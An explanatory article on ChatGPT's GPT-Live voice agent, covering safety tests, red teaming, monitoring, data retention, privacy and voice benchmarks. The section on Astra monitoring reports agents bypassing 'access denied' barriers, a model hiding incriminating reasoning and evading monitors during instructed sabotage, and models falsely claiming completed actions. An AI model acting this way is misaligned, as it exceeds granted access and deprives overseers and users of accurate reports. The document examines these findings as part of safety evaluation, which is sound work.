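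OpenAI warns that good results on synthetic prompts "may not translate to production behavior". Real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and some users repeatedly try to get an unsafe answer. OpenAI does not specify in its description of the real-speech test whether GPT-Live received the recordings or transcripts of them. If it received only transcripts, the test could not show how it responds to a frightened or slurred voice.

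### Emotional reliance

The fall from 0.88 to 0.82 is in the score for emotional reliance, roughly an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot for support or company. OpenAI says the fall was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. But it doesn't give the number of examples, so readers can't judge how large a real decline the test could have missed. GPT-Live-1 mini scored 0.78, the same as its predecessor, and both models improved on the synthetic prompts.

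Emotional dependency is a greater concern for voice than for text. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* refers to research in which heavy users of voice models were more prone to it, and argues that a more human-sounding voice will probably increase the risk. OpenAI can't easily make the voice less human-sounding, because natural conversation is GPT-Live's main selling point.

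Scoring individual responses is also a limited way to study dependence, which develops over weeks. OpenAI tests its text models in simulated extended conversations with a difficult user, where Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance. The GPT-Live card reports no equivalent test. People who talk to Live for hours because they are lonely are a greater concern than those who use Voice for five minutes to brief Work, who are presumably at little risk.

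A friendly voice might lead people who use Live for errands to trust it enough to stop checking the recipient on an approval card. OpenAI's tests don't address this.

### Red teaming and live safety checks

Before launch, OpenAI also employed red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They included outsiders and worked in several languages. They first tested a version with no safety training, then did two more rounds as OpenAI added safeguards. In every round, they worked without the automatic checks that protect the finished product, so that these could not hide weaknesses in the model.

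The first round of testing led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. Voice cloning and impersonation were less of a concern because the models already followed OpenAI's rules on them. The testers also looked at scams and manipulation, and at whether the models would try to identify a speaker or infer sensitive traits from a voice. OpenAI concluded that its fixes were robust but gave no success rates, so this evidence is weaker than the two sets of scores.

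During a call, automatic checks examine what the user says and what GPT-Live generates. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* describes them as running alongside the conversation. The checks can steer or interrupt a response, play a spoken safety message or show sources of support in text. In higher-risk cases, they can end the call. OpenAI may also make the service work less well for a user after repeated abuse.

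Checks on spoken responses have to act while the phone is speaking, whereas a check on a written answer can finish before any text appears. A user may therefore hear the start of a response before the system cuts it off. OpenAI hasn't published figures on how often the checks interrupt harmless conversations.

Since 31 July, supported audio from GPT-Live has also carried a SynthID watermark, a signal in the sound that OpenAI's public verification tool can detect. The watermark helps people who receive a suspicious recording, but it does not prevent mistaken emails.

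### The promised reassessment

The July card includes no tests of prompt injection or of connected apps such as email and calendars. OpenAI published it 11 weeks before plugins came to Live. In the card, OpenAI described the cybersecurity risk from the voice models as highly constrained, because they could not run code and had little access to tools except through the models they delegated to. The company promised to reassess its cybersecurity safeguards "before enabling additional tools".

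Whether plugins count as additional tools depends on which model calls them, which the September release note doesn't specify. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* explains that the voice model in developers' own products can delegate tool calls to a text model such as GPT-6 Astra. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* describes GPT-Live at launch as handing tasks that need several tools to GPT-5.5. A background text model most likely calls the plugins in ChatGPT too.

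If so, GPT-Live itself gained no new tools in September, and OpenAI could reasonably have decided that its promise didn't apply. That reading fits the promise's wording better than its purpose, because by October someone talking to Live could change a calendar, which they couldn't do in August, regardless of which model made the change.

No public reassessment specific to the September release is known, though OpenAI may have done one internally. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's page of system cards, lists a card for GPT-Live-1.1, the voice model released three weeks after plugins. That card is the first place to look for an updated account of the voice model's tools.

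The GPT-6 Astra card reports that OpenAI tested Astra, a background model, in typed Chat conversations where it could act through connected plugins, and found it better than its predecessor at recognising harmful requests. If the background model handles plugins in Voice, much of that safety training should carry over. The test doesn't cover risks the voice model adds, such as a misheard name or an instruction from someone else in the room.

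### Extra monitoring of GPT-6 Astra

A task can also go wrong without an attacker if the agent misunderstands what it is allowed to do. In one OpenAI test, when agents met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off controls that might have stopped many of the attempts. Still, a user who asks for a report wouldn't expect the agent to look for another way into a folder that a colleague had restricted.

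OpenAI therefore monitors every task in which Astra uses tools, whether the user typed or spoke the request. The monitor looks for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the user or OpenAI intended. If it detects signs that Astra has misread its instructions, OpenAI may pause or stop the conversation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the monitor as a second safeguard after the model's training, and notes that it takes significant computing power. OpenAI modelled it on an internal system that alerts staff who can halt a task. OpenAI hasn't explained whether a person reviews each pause in a customer's conversation.

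The monitor relies partly on Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI found that Astra controls this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes escaped the internal monitors. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade detection. An ordinary misunderstanding should be easier to catch, since a model that has misread a request has no reason to hide the mistake.

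OpenAI announced this monitoring for Astra, so tasks on Sol, Terra or Luna might not receive it. Users can protect themselves somewhat by asking what ChatGPT did, since a question like "Which files did you open, and who can see the document?" is more likely to reveal a problem than "All done?" The answer may still be wrong. In OpenAI's tests on coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra, for instance by claiming to have completed actions it hadn't.

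### What OpenAI keeps from a call

A Live conversation leaves a recording as well as a transcript. OpenAI treats the two differently:

| Material | How long OpenAI keeps it | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Audio from Live and Advanced | 30 days | Only if the user chooses to share it |
| Audio from Standard | Until transcription ends, unless the user shares audio for training | Only if the user chooses to share it |
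| Transcript | With the chat | Possible if "Improve the model for everyone" is on, depending on plan and settings |

OpenAI told jjtechish, in *HOW TO*, that it keeps the audio clips so that users can resume conversations. It keeps them for 30 days and deletes them within 30 days if a user deletes the chat, so deleting the chat may not remove them much sooner. Deletion matters more for the written chat, which otherwise stays in the user's history.

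OpenAI may keep audio longer for security, safety or legal reasons. Deleting a chat doesn't remove a clip that the user agreed to share for training if OpenAI has already separated it from the account. Archiving a chat doesn't delete anything.

When OpenAI retires Standard on 11 December, people who chose it because it discards audio after transcription will have their next voice conversation stored for 30 days.

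Both training settings are under Settings > Data Controls. "Improve the model for everyone" covers transcripts and other files from voice conversations. Users can separately turn on "Include your audio recordings", but only when the first setting is on. OpenAI staff may listen to shared clips, for example to find out where ChatGPT misheard something. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in clips before it trains on them. If a user later stops sharing, OpenAI may continue to use clips it has already separated from the account.

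Someone can therefore keep all recordings out of training and still contribute every word as text. People worried about the microphone can easily miss this because they look for the audio setting. Turning off "Improve the model for everyone" keeps both audio and text out of training.

For connected apps, the Voice help page says only that existing data permissions still apply. It gives no separate retention period for emails or files that ChatGPT reads during a call. If a user asks what a doctor's email said, Live's answer becomes part of the transcript, and deleting the email from Gmail would not remove that answer. It seems safest to assume that the transcript's training setting applies to the answer as well.

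Since 20 October, users on personal plans have been able to lock a chat, which hides it from their history and search until they enter a PIN or unlock it with the device. This protects the chat from someone who borrows the phone. Locking a chat doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps it or whether OpenAI may train on it.

### Bystanders and locked phones

ChatGPT has no wake word, so it doesn't listen for its name as Siri or Alexa does. OpenAI told jjtechish that the microphone turns on only when the user taps the Voice button. But with two optional settings, the microphone can be live before the user taps anything inside the app. "Start with Voice" starts a call when the app opens to a new conversation, and a similar setting does the same in CarPlay.

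During a call, the microphone picks up anyone nearby. A passing colleague who has not seen the user's privacy settings may be recorded in a clip that OpenAI keeps for 30 days. If the user shares recordings for training, the colleague's voice may be included. People nearby can also hear Live read email aloud unless the user wears headphones. Even with headphones, a spoken request on a train may reveal a client's name.

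jjtechish, who likes the feature, admits to having forgotten during a conversation that ChatGPT was on the other end. Forgetting that a call is still open is easier with background conversations on, because locking the screen ends most people's sense that they are using a phone but doesn't end the call. The exit control does, and so does force-closing the app.

An open call on a locked phone may also let someone else ask questions. OpenAI doesn't describe any check that the speaker is the account's owner, and Live sometimes responds to people who weren't addressing it. A flatmate who picked up the phone during a call could perhaps ask "What's in my latest email?" and hear the answer, since reading needs no approval under the default setting. Sending a reply would usually require a tap on the screen. Choosing "Always ask" for email prevents most of this access, but the owner then gets a prompt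 for each of their own questions too.

Text on the lock screen creates a similar risk, even if nothing is said aloud. When iPhones began showing Live content there in August, it was likely to be a recipe or a search result, but now it could be a line from a private message. It is safer to end the call or turn off background conversations before leaving a phone face up on a meeting table.

Losing a phone is more serious when other accounts are connected to ChatGPT, because a thief who unlocks the phone may reach all of them. On 25 September, OpenAI added a security history that lists sign-ins with the time, device and approximate location. The owner can check it from a computer, under Settings > Security and login on the web.

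## How well speaking works for directing an agent

When GPT-Live launched in July, Atty Eleti, the product lead for ChatGPT Voice, predicted that people would eventually use "voice as kind of the primary interface to computing", according to Axios. He also expected them to manage agents' long, complex work by voice. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that more than 150 million people a week were already talking to ChatGPT.

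The 150 million figure doesn't show demand for spoken agent tasks. It combines Voice with Dictation, and someone who dictates a question and reads the answer is using speech mainly as a faster way to type. OpenAI's examples of what these users do are getting hands-free help, practising languages, telling bedtime stories and chatting on a commute. The figure also predates Voice in Work on phones by 11 weeks.

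### Voice and text on the same tasks

The most direct comparison of spoken and typed tasks comes from τ-Voice, a benchmark by researchers at Princeton University and Sierra, which sells customer service agents. Barres, one of its developers, lists it as part of τ³-Bench, a set of tests released on 18 March 2026. OpenAI used a variant of its telecom tasks for GPT-Live's launch.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents on 278 customer service tasks that already existed for text agents. An agent might have to exchange a jigsaw puzzle, change a flight or sort out a phone bill. It can look up and change records in a simulated company database, and must follow the company's rules.

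GPT-4.1 writes the words of a simulated customer, including fillers such as "um", and another model speaks them. In the realistic version, customers have varied accents, and the software adds background noise, coughs, gaps in the sound and remarks to someone else in the room. A model also checks every two seconds whether the customer should interrupt or murmur "mm-hmm". The clean version has American accents and none of these disturbances, though the audio is still telephone quality.

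The researchers score a call by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one, so an agent that exchanges the wrong item fails even if it is pleasant to talk to. They also check whether the agent gave the caller the right information.

In text, GPT-5 completed 85 percent of the tasks. The voice agents did much worse:

| Voice agent | Clean audio | Realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok | 51% | 38% |
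| OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 49% | 35% |
| Google's Gemini Live 2.5 | 31% | 26% |

Speech probably causes only part of the gap. GPT-5 reasons before it answers. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't, completed 54 percent of the tasks, only 3 points more than Grok did with clean audio. Much of the voice agents' disadvantage may therefore have come from weaker reasoning, which GPT-Live's design addresses by delegating reasoning to another model.

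Some of the failures could affect anyone directing an agent by voice. Agents often got names and email addresses wrong, even when the caller spelled them out, and then couldn't verify the customer's identity. One told a caller that it had updated a shipping address when it hadn't tried to. Someone whose phone is in a pocket may have only the spoken confirmation to rely on, so important changes are worth checking in the relevant app.

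Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that the best score for voice agents rose from 30 percent for a model released in August 2025 to 67 percent for Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. Sierra credits the last and largest jump, of 29 points, to reasoning. The best text models still scored higher, at about 85 percent.

### The newest results

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests them on τ-Voice tasks and in live calls with people. Each person does the same task with two unnamed models and chooses the one they prefer. Example tasks in its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* include booking a dental check-up and ordering two pizzas and a side dish for less than $45.

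The table shows early December results for selected models on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. The preference rating works like a chess rating, with GPT-Realtime-1.5 fixed at 1,000.

| Voice model | τ-Voice tasks completed | Tasks completed in live calls with people | Preference rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 | 82.8% | 93.0% | 1,051 |
| Gemini 4 Live | 75.0% | 90.8% | 949 |
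| GPT-Live-1 with Astra, medium effort | 74.5% | 88.3% | 984 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 94.8% | 1,062 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol, low effort | 59.3% | 90.2% | 1,001 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1, high effort | 45.7% | 91.2% | 954 |

With Astra as its background model, GPT-Live-1 was among the better models on the harder τ-Voice tasks. The differences between it, Gemini 4 Live and Grok Voice 3.0 are small enough to be due to chance. The comparison isn't quite equal, because GPT-Live-1 gets extra instructions to pass reasoning and actions to Astra.

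The two GPT-Live-1 rows use the same voice model, but their τ-Voice scores differ by 15 points. This independently supports the idea that the background model and its effort setting largely determine how well GPT-Live handles difficult tasks. In live calls, the version with Sol did slightly better. A more powerful background model may not help much with simple errands.

GPT-Live's conversational style did less well in the live calls. Judging by the ratings, people would prefer Grok Voice 3.0 to GPT-Live-1 with Astra about 61 percent of the time. In OpenAI's launch tests, people strongly preferred GPT-Live, but only over Advanced, the company's older product.

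*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher τ-Voice score for GPT-Live-1, 84.7 percent, from Sierra's leaderboard at the end of October. The two scores may differ because of the background model, effort setting or version of the test. Version 2.0 has a different simulated caller and fewer tasks than version 1.0, and Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions aren't comparable. The higher score therefore doesn't establish that voice has caught up with text models, which scored 85 percent earlier.

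Scores also depend heavily on the kind of task. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five voice agents, but not GPT-Live, in banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and street navigation. One agent's success rate ranged from 20 to 67 percent depending on the subject. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 did best overall, completing 49 percent of the tasks. Someone who finds that Voice handles a calendar well still has reason to be cautious the first time they use it for an insurance claim.

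All these tests used the versions of the models that developers can buy, with simulated tools. They didn't cover ChatGPT's own plugins, approval cards or Work.

### Changing a request halfway through

People often correct themselves as they speak, and a corrected request is harder for an agent than a clean one. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice systems on 100 recordings of 12 people, with natural hesitations and changes of mind. In one example, a person asks for a flight to New York, then changes it to Boston. GPT-Realtime-1.5 did best, completing 60 percent of all tasks and 59 percent of those with a self-correction. A chain of separate transcription, text and speech models completed only 18 percent of the tasks with a self-correction. The paper came out in April, before GPT-Live launched.

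*Joi-Bench-Task*, published in November, tests how well agents handle changes made after they start work. Of these tests, it is the most like a call with Work. The Tencent researchers gave five voice agents everyday requests such as planning a journey or organising a meal. They paired GPT-Live-1 with GPT-5.6 Terra. In three of the seven kinds of test, a simulated user asked for five things at once, then changed the request while the agent was working. For example, a driver whose battery was low might ask to hear about charging points first.

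| What the user did during the task | GPT-Live followed the change | GPT-Live reported every result still wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Made no change | Not applicable | 90% |
| Asked for one result first | 80% | 85% |
| Withdrew one request | 40% | 90% |
| Added a request | 75% | 55% |

GPT-Live did worst on withdrawn requests. In 12 of 20 conversations, it still gave a result that the user no longer wanted, possibly because a cancellation has to affect both models. The background model may already have finished the search, and the voice model then has to leave out the result. In this test the mistake only wasted time, but in real use the withdrawn request could be to send an email. It is safer to ask ChatGPT to confirm that it has cancelled an action, and then to check yourself.

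GPT-Realtime-1.5, the older model, followed at least 90 percent of the changes of each kind. But it handled requests one at a time and took an average of 37 seconds to start each one, compared with under 7 seconds for GPT-Live. When GPT-Live was handling several requests, it took an average of 34 seconds to report a finished result.

GPT-Live was the best of the five agents tested at recovering from interruptions. When the user asked it to pause during a spoken report, it always continued afterwards and left nothing out. When the user asked a question instead, it omitted 7 percent of the information, while the other four agents omitted between 40 and 80 percent. Users can interrupt GPT-Live's summaries fairly safely, but it may not apply every change they request to the task. Each condition had only 20 conversations, all in English with synthetic speech and no background noise.

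GPT-Live still has trouble with pauses. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested it with a 1.5-second silence in the middle of a sentence. It handled the pause correctly in only 21 to 23 of 30 cases, although the test counted even a brief "mhmm" as a failure. Its overall timing score was 86 percent as a user would hear it, but fell to 56 percent when the researchers removed about 1.5 seconds of network delay. The delay probably hid some responses that GPT-Live had started too early, so it could interrupt users more often on a faster connection.

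The same researchers also tested whether voice systems remembered what a user had and hadn't told them in conversations of more than 20 turns. In one conversation, the user asks which shop to go to but has never named one. The commercial systems, including GPT-Live, answered 67 to 88 percent of these questions correctly. It therefore helps to ask ChatGPT to repeat the final instructions before a long call with Work ends.

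### Giving a brief and checking the result

The case for speaking instructions is strongest on a phone, where typing is slow. In *Speech Is 3x Faster than Typing for English and Mandarin Text Entry on Mobile Devices*, Ruan and colleagues (2016) found that people entered English text three times as fast by speaking as with a phone keyboard, and made about a fifth fewer errors. But the researchers gave participants the phrases to enter, so the study didn't measure how long it takes to work out what to ask for.

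A 120-word brief takes 48 seconds to say at 150 words a minute, and 2 minutes and 24 seconds to type at 50 words a minute. Speaking saves the user about a minute and a half, but that time is easily lost if ChatGPT mishears a name and needs two more exchanges to get it right. The larger benefit may be that people who can speak freely give more background, such as why they need the report and who will read it. An agent can usually ignore an unnecessary detail more easily than it can guess a missing one.

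Voice is slower than text, however, for receiving the agent's results. Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. A 2,000-word report would take about 8 minutes to read at that rate, and about 13 minutes to hear at 150 words a minute.

The difference is larger in practice, because people rarely check a document by reading it once from beginning to end. They look at the conclusion, go back to the table it depends on, and compare two figures on different pages. A listener has to remember the first figure while waiting for the second. Few people could listen to the 20 values in a table with five rows and four columns and notice that the total is wrong. Speech also can't show whether a chart has the right labels or a slide has too much text.

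Asking for a summary saves time but makes checking less reliable. The same system produced both the document and the summary, so the summary may repeat a mistake or leave out the paragraph that contains it. A specific question, such as "What is the total, and which three figures did you add?", at least gives the listener something to verify.

Listening can be enough to review a short message. Hearing a four-sentence email read aloud helps the user notice an unfriendly tone or a missing thank-you, though the recipient's address and any figures still need checking on screen. For most longer tasks, it is probably best to speak the brief, discuss progress by voice, and read the result on a screen.

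### Reviews of GPT-Live

A reviewer worked in much the same way in July, before Live had plugins or could direct Work on a phone. Amanda Caswell's *I planned an entire weekend getaway using ChatGPT’s voice mode*, in Tom's Guide, describes planning a trip for a family of five with a budget of $2,000. She interrupted GPT-Live when a hotel was too expensive, changed the destination from the mountains to the coast, and asked what to do if it rained. GPT-Live remembered the budget and the maximum driving time throughout. At the end she returned to the screen and typed a request for a day-by-day itinerary.

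Caswell found speaking easier than typing because she could work out what she wanted as she talked. She estimated that having ChatGPT collect the initial prices and other details saved her an hour of switching between browser tabs, though she advised readers to check opening hours and availability themselves. Her main complaint was that she couldn't see the conversation on screen while talking. Engadget's *How to use ChatGPT's new, more natural Voice Mode for conversations* explains that users can scroll down to see the transcript, so the control may have been easy to miss.

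The Engadget reviewer, who normally prefers to type, was also positive. GPT-Live no longer interrupted mid-sentence, and the reviewer soon stopped thinking about the fact that they were talking to an AI. Choosing a higher level of reasoning added only a second or two of delay. This review also describes GPT-Live before the September release, and covers conversation more than finished work.

Caswell was much less enthusiastic about the older voice feature. Before GPT-Live launched, she complained in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's Voice mode is 'back' yet still incredibly cringe* that the voices sounded too polished and the pauses felt like interruptions. Listening also slowed her down because she types fast and skims faster. GPT-Live seems to have fixed the interruptions for her, but full-duplex speech can't make listening as fast as skimming.

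There is less evidence from after the September release, though Schwartz's TechRadar test of plugins was favourable. The earlier reviews help judge how GPT-Live handles a conversation, but they can't show whether a spoken brief to Work produces a good report.

### Accessibility and driving

Speaking can make an agent usable for someone who can't type easily because of a tremor, an injury or poor eyesight, but the people who could benefit most may also get the worst results. In the τ-Voice tests on retail tasks, adding varied accents to otherwise clean audio reduced the success rate by 10 points on average. The drop was 18 points for xAI's agent, 11 for OpenAI's and 1 for Google's.

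Ray and colleagues used synthetic accents, so they treat these figures only as a guide. They also didn't test GPT-Live. They warn that voice agents may work poorly for people with speech impediments, but they didn't test this. Users whose speech ChatGPT often mishears may do better to dictate the brief and correct the text before sending it.

A blind user's screen reader can read an approval card aloud and help the user press the button, but its speech may overlap with GPT-Live's. Muting or ending the call before reviewing the card should help. People who use screen readers often listen at much higher speeds than ordinary conversation, so using the screen reader for a finished document may be faster than asking Live to read it.

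Voice commands can distract drivers even when both hands stay on the wheel. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reported in 2015 that drivers could remain distracted for up to 27 seconds after giving a command with the worst voice systems it tested. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 375 metres in that time. Those older systems were often frustrating, so GPT-Live may take less effort per request. But it also encourages longer conversations, and correcting a presentation takes more thought than changing the music. A driver could reasonably ask for the time of the next meeting, but briefing Work is better left until the car is parked.

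### Rival assistants

OpenAI was not the first company to let people act on their accounts by voice. Google announced new productivity features for Gemini Live, its voice assistant, in August 2026, a month before plugins came to ChatGPT's Live. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) cites Google's post.

Anthropic introduced a voice mode in Claude's mobile apps in May 2025, and paying users could ask it about their Gmail and Google Calendar. *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (2026) groups Claude's voice mode with GPT-Live and Codex, used together, as products that join natural speech to a general-purpose assistant. In September, Anthropic began merging Claude's chat and agent modes, which gave users a simpler starting point for requests that grow into longer tasks.

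Amazon designed Alexa mainly for speech, often on devices with no screen. In February 2025, it introduced Alexa+, a version based on large language models. In one of Amazon's examples, Alexa+ would arrange an oven repair by finding a repair service online, booking it and reporting back. This is similar to what Work does with its cloud browser, but OpenAI concentrates on documents and other office work rather than household errands.

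Apple's Siri has long been able to read a dictated text message aloud and send it after a spoken "yes". ChatGPT can draft a more complicated reply using information from several accounts, but sending it usually requires a tap. For a simple message like "I'm running ten minutes late", Siri may still be more convenient to use hands-free.
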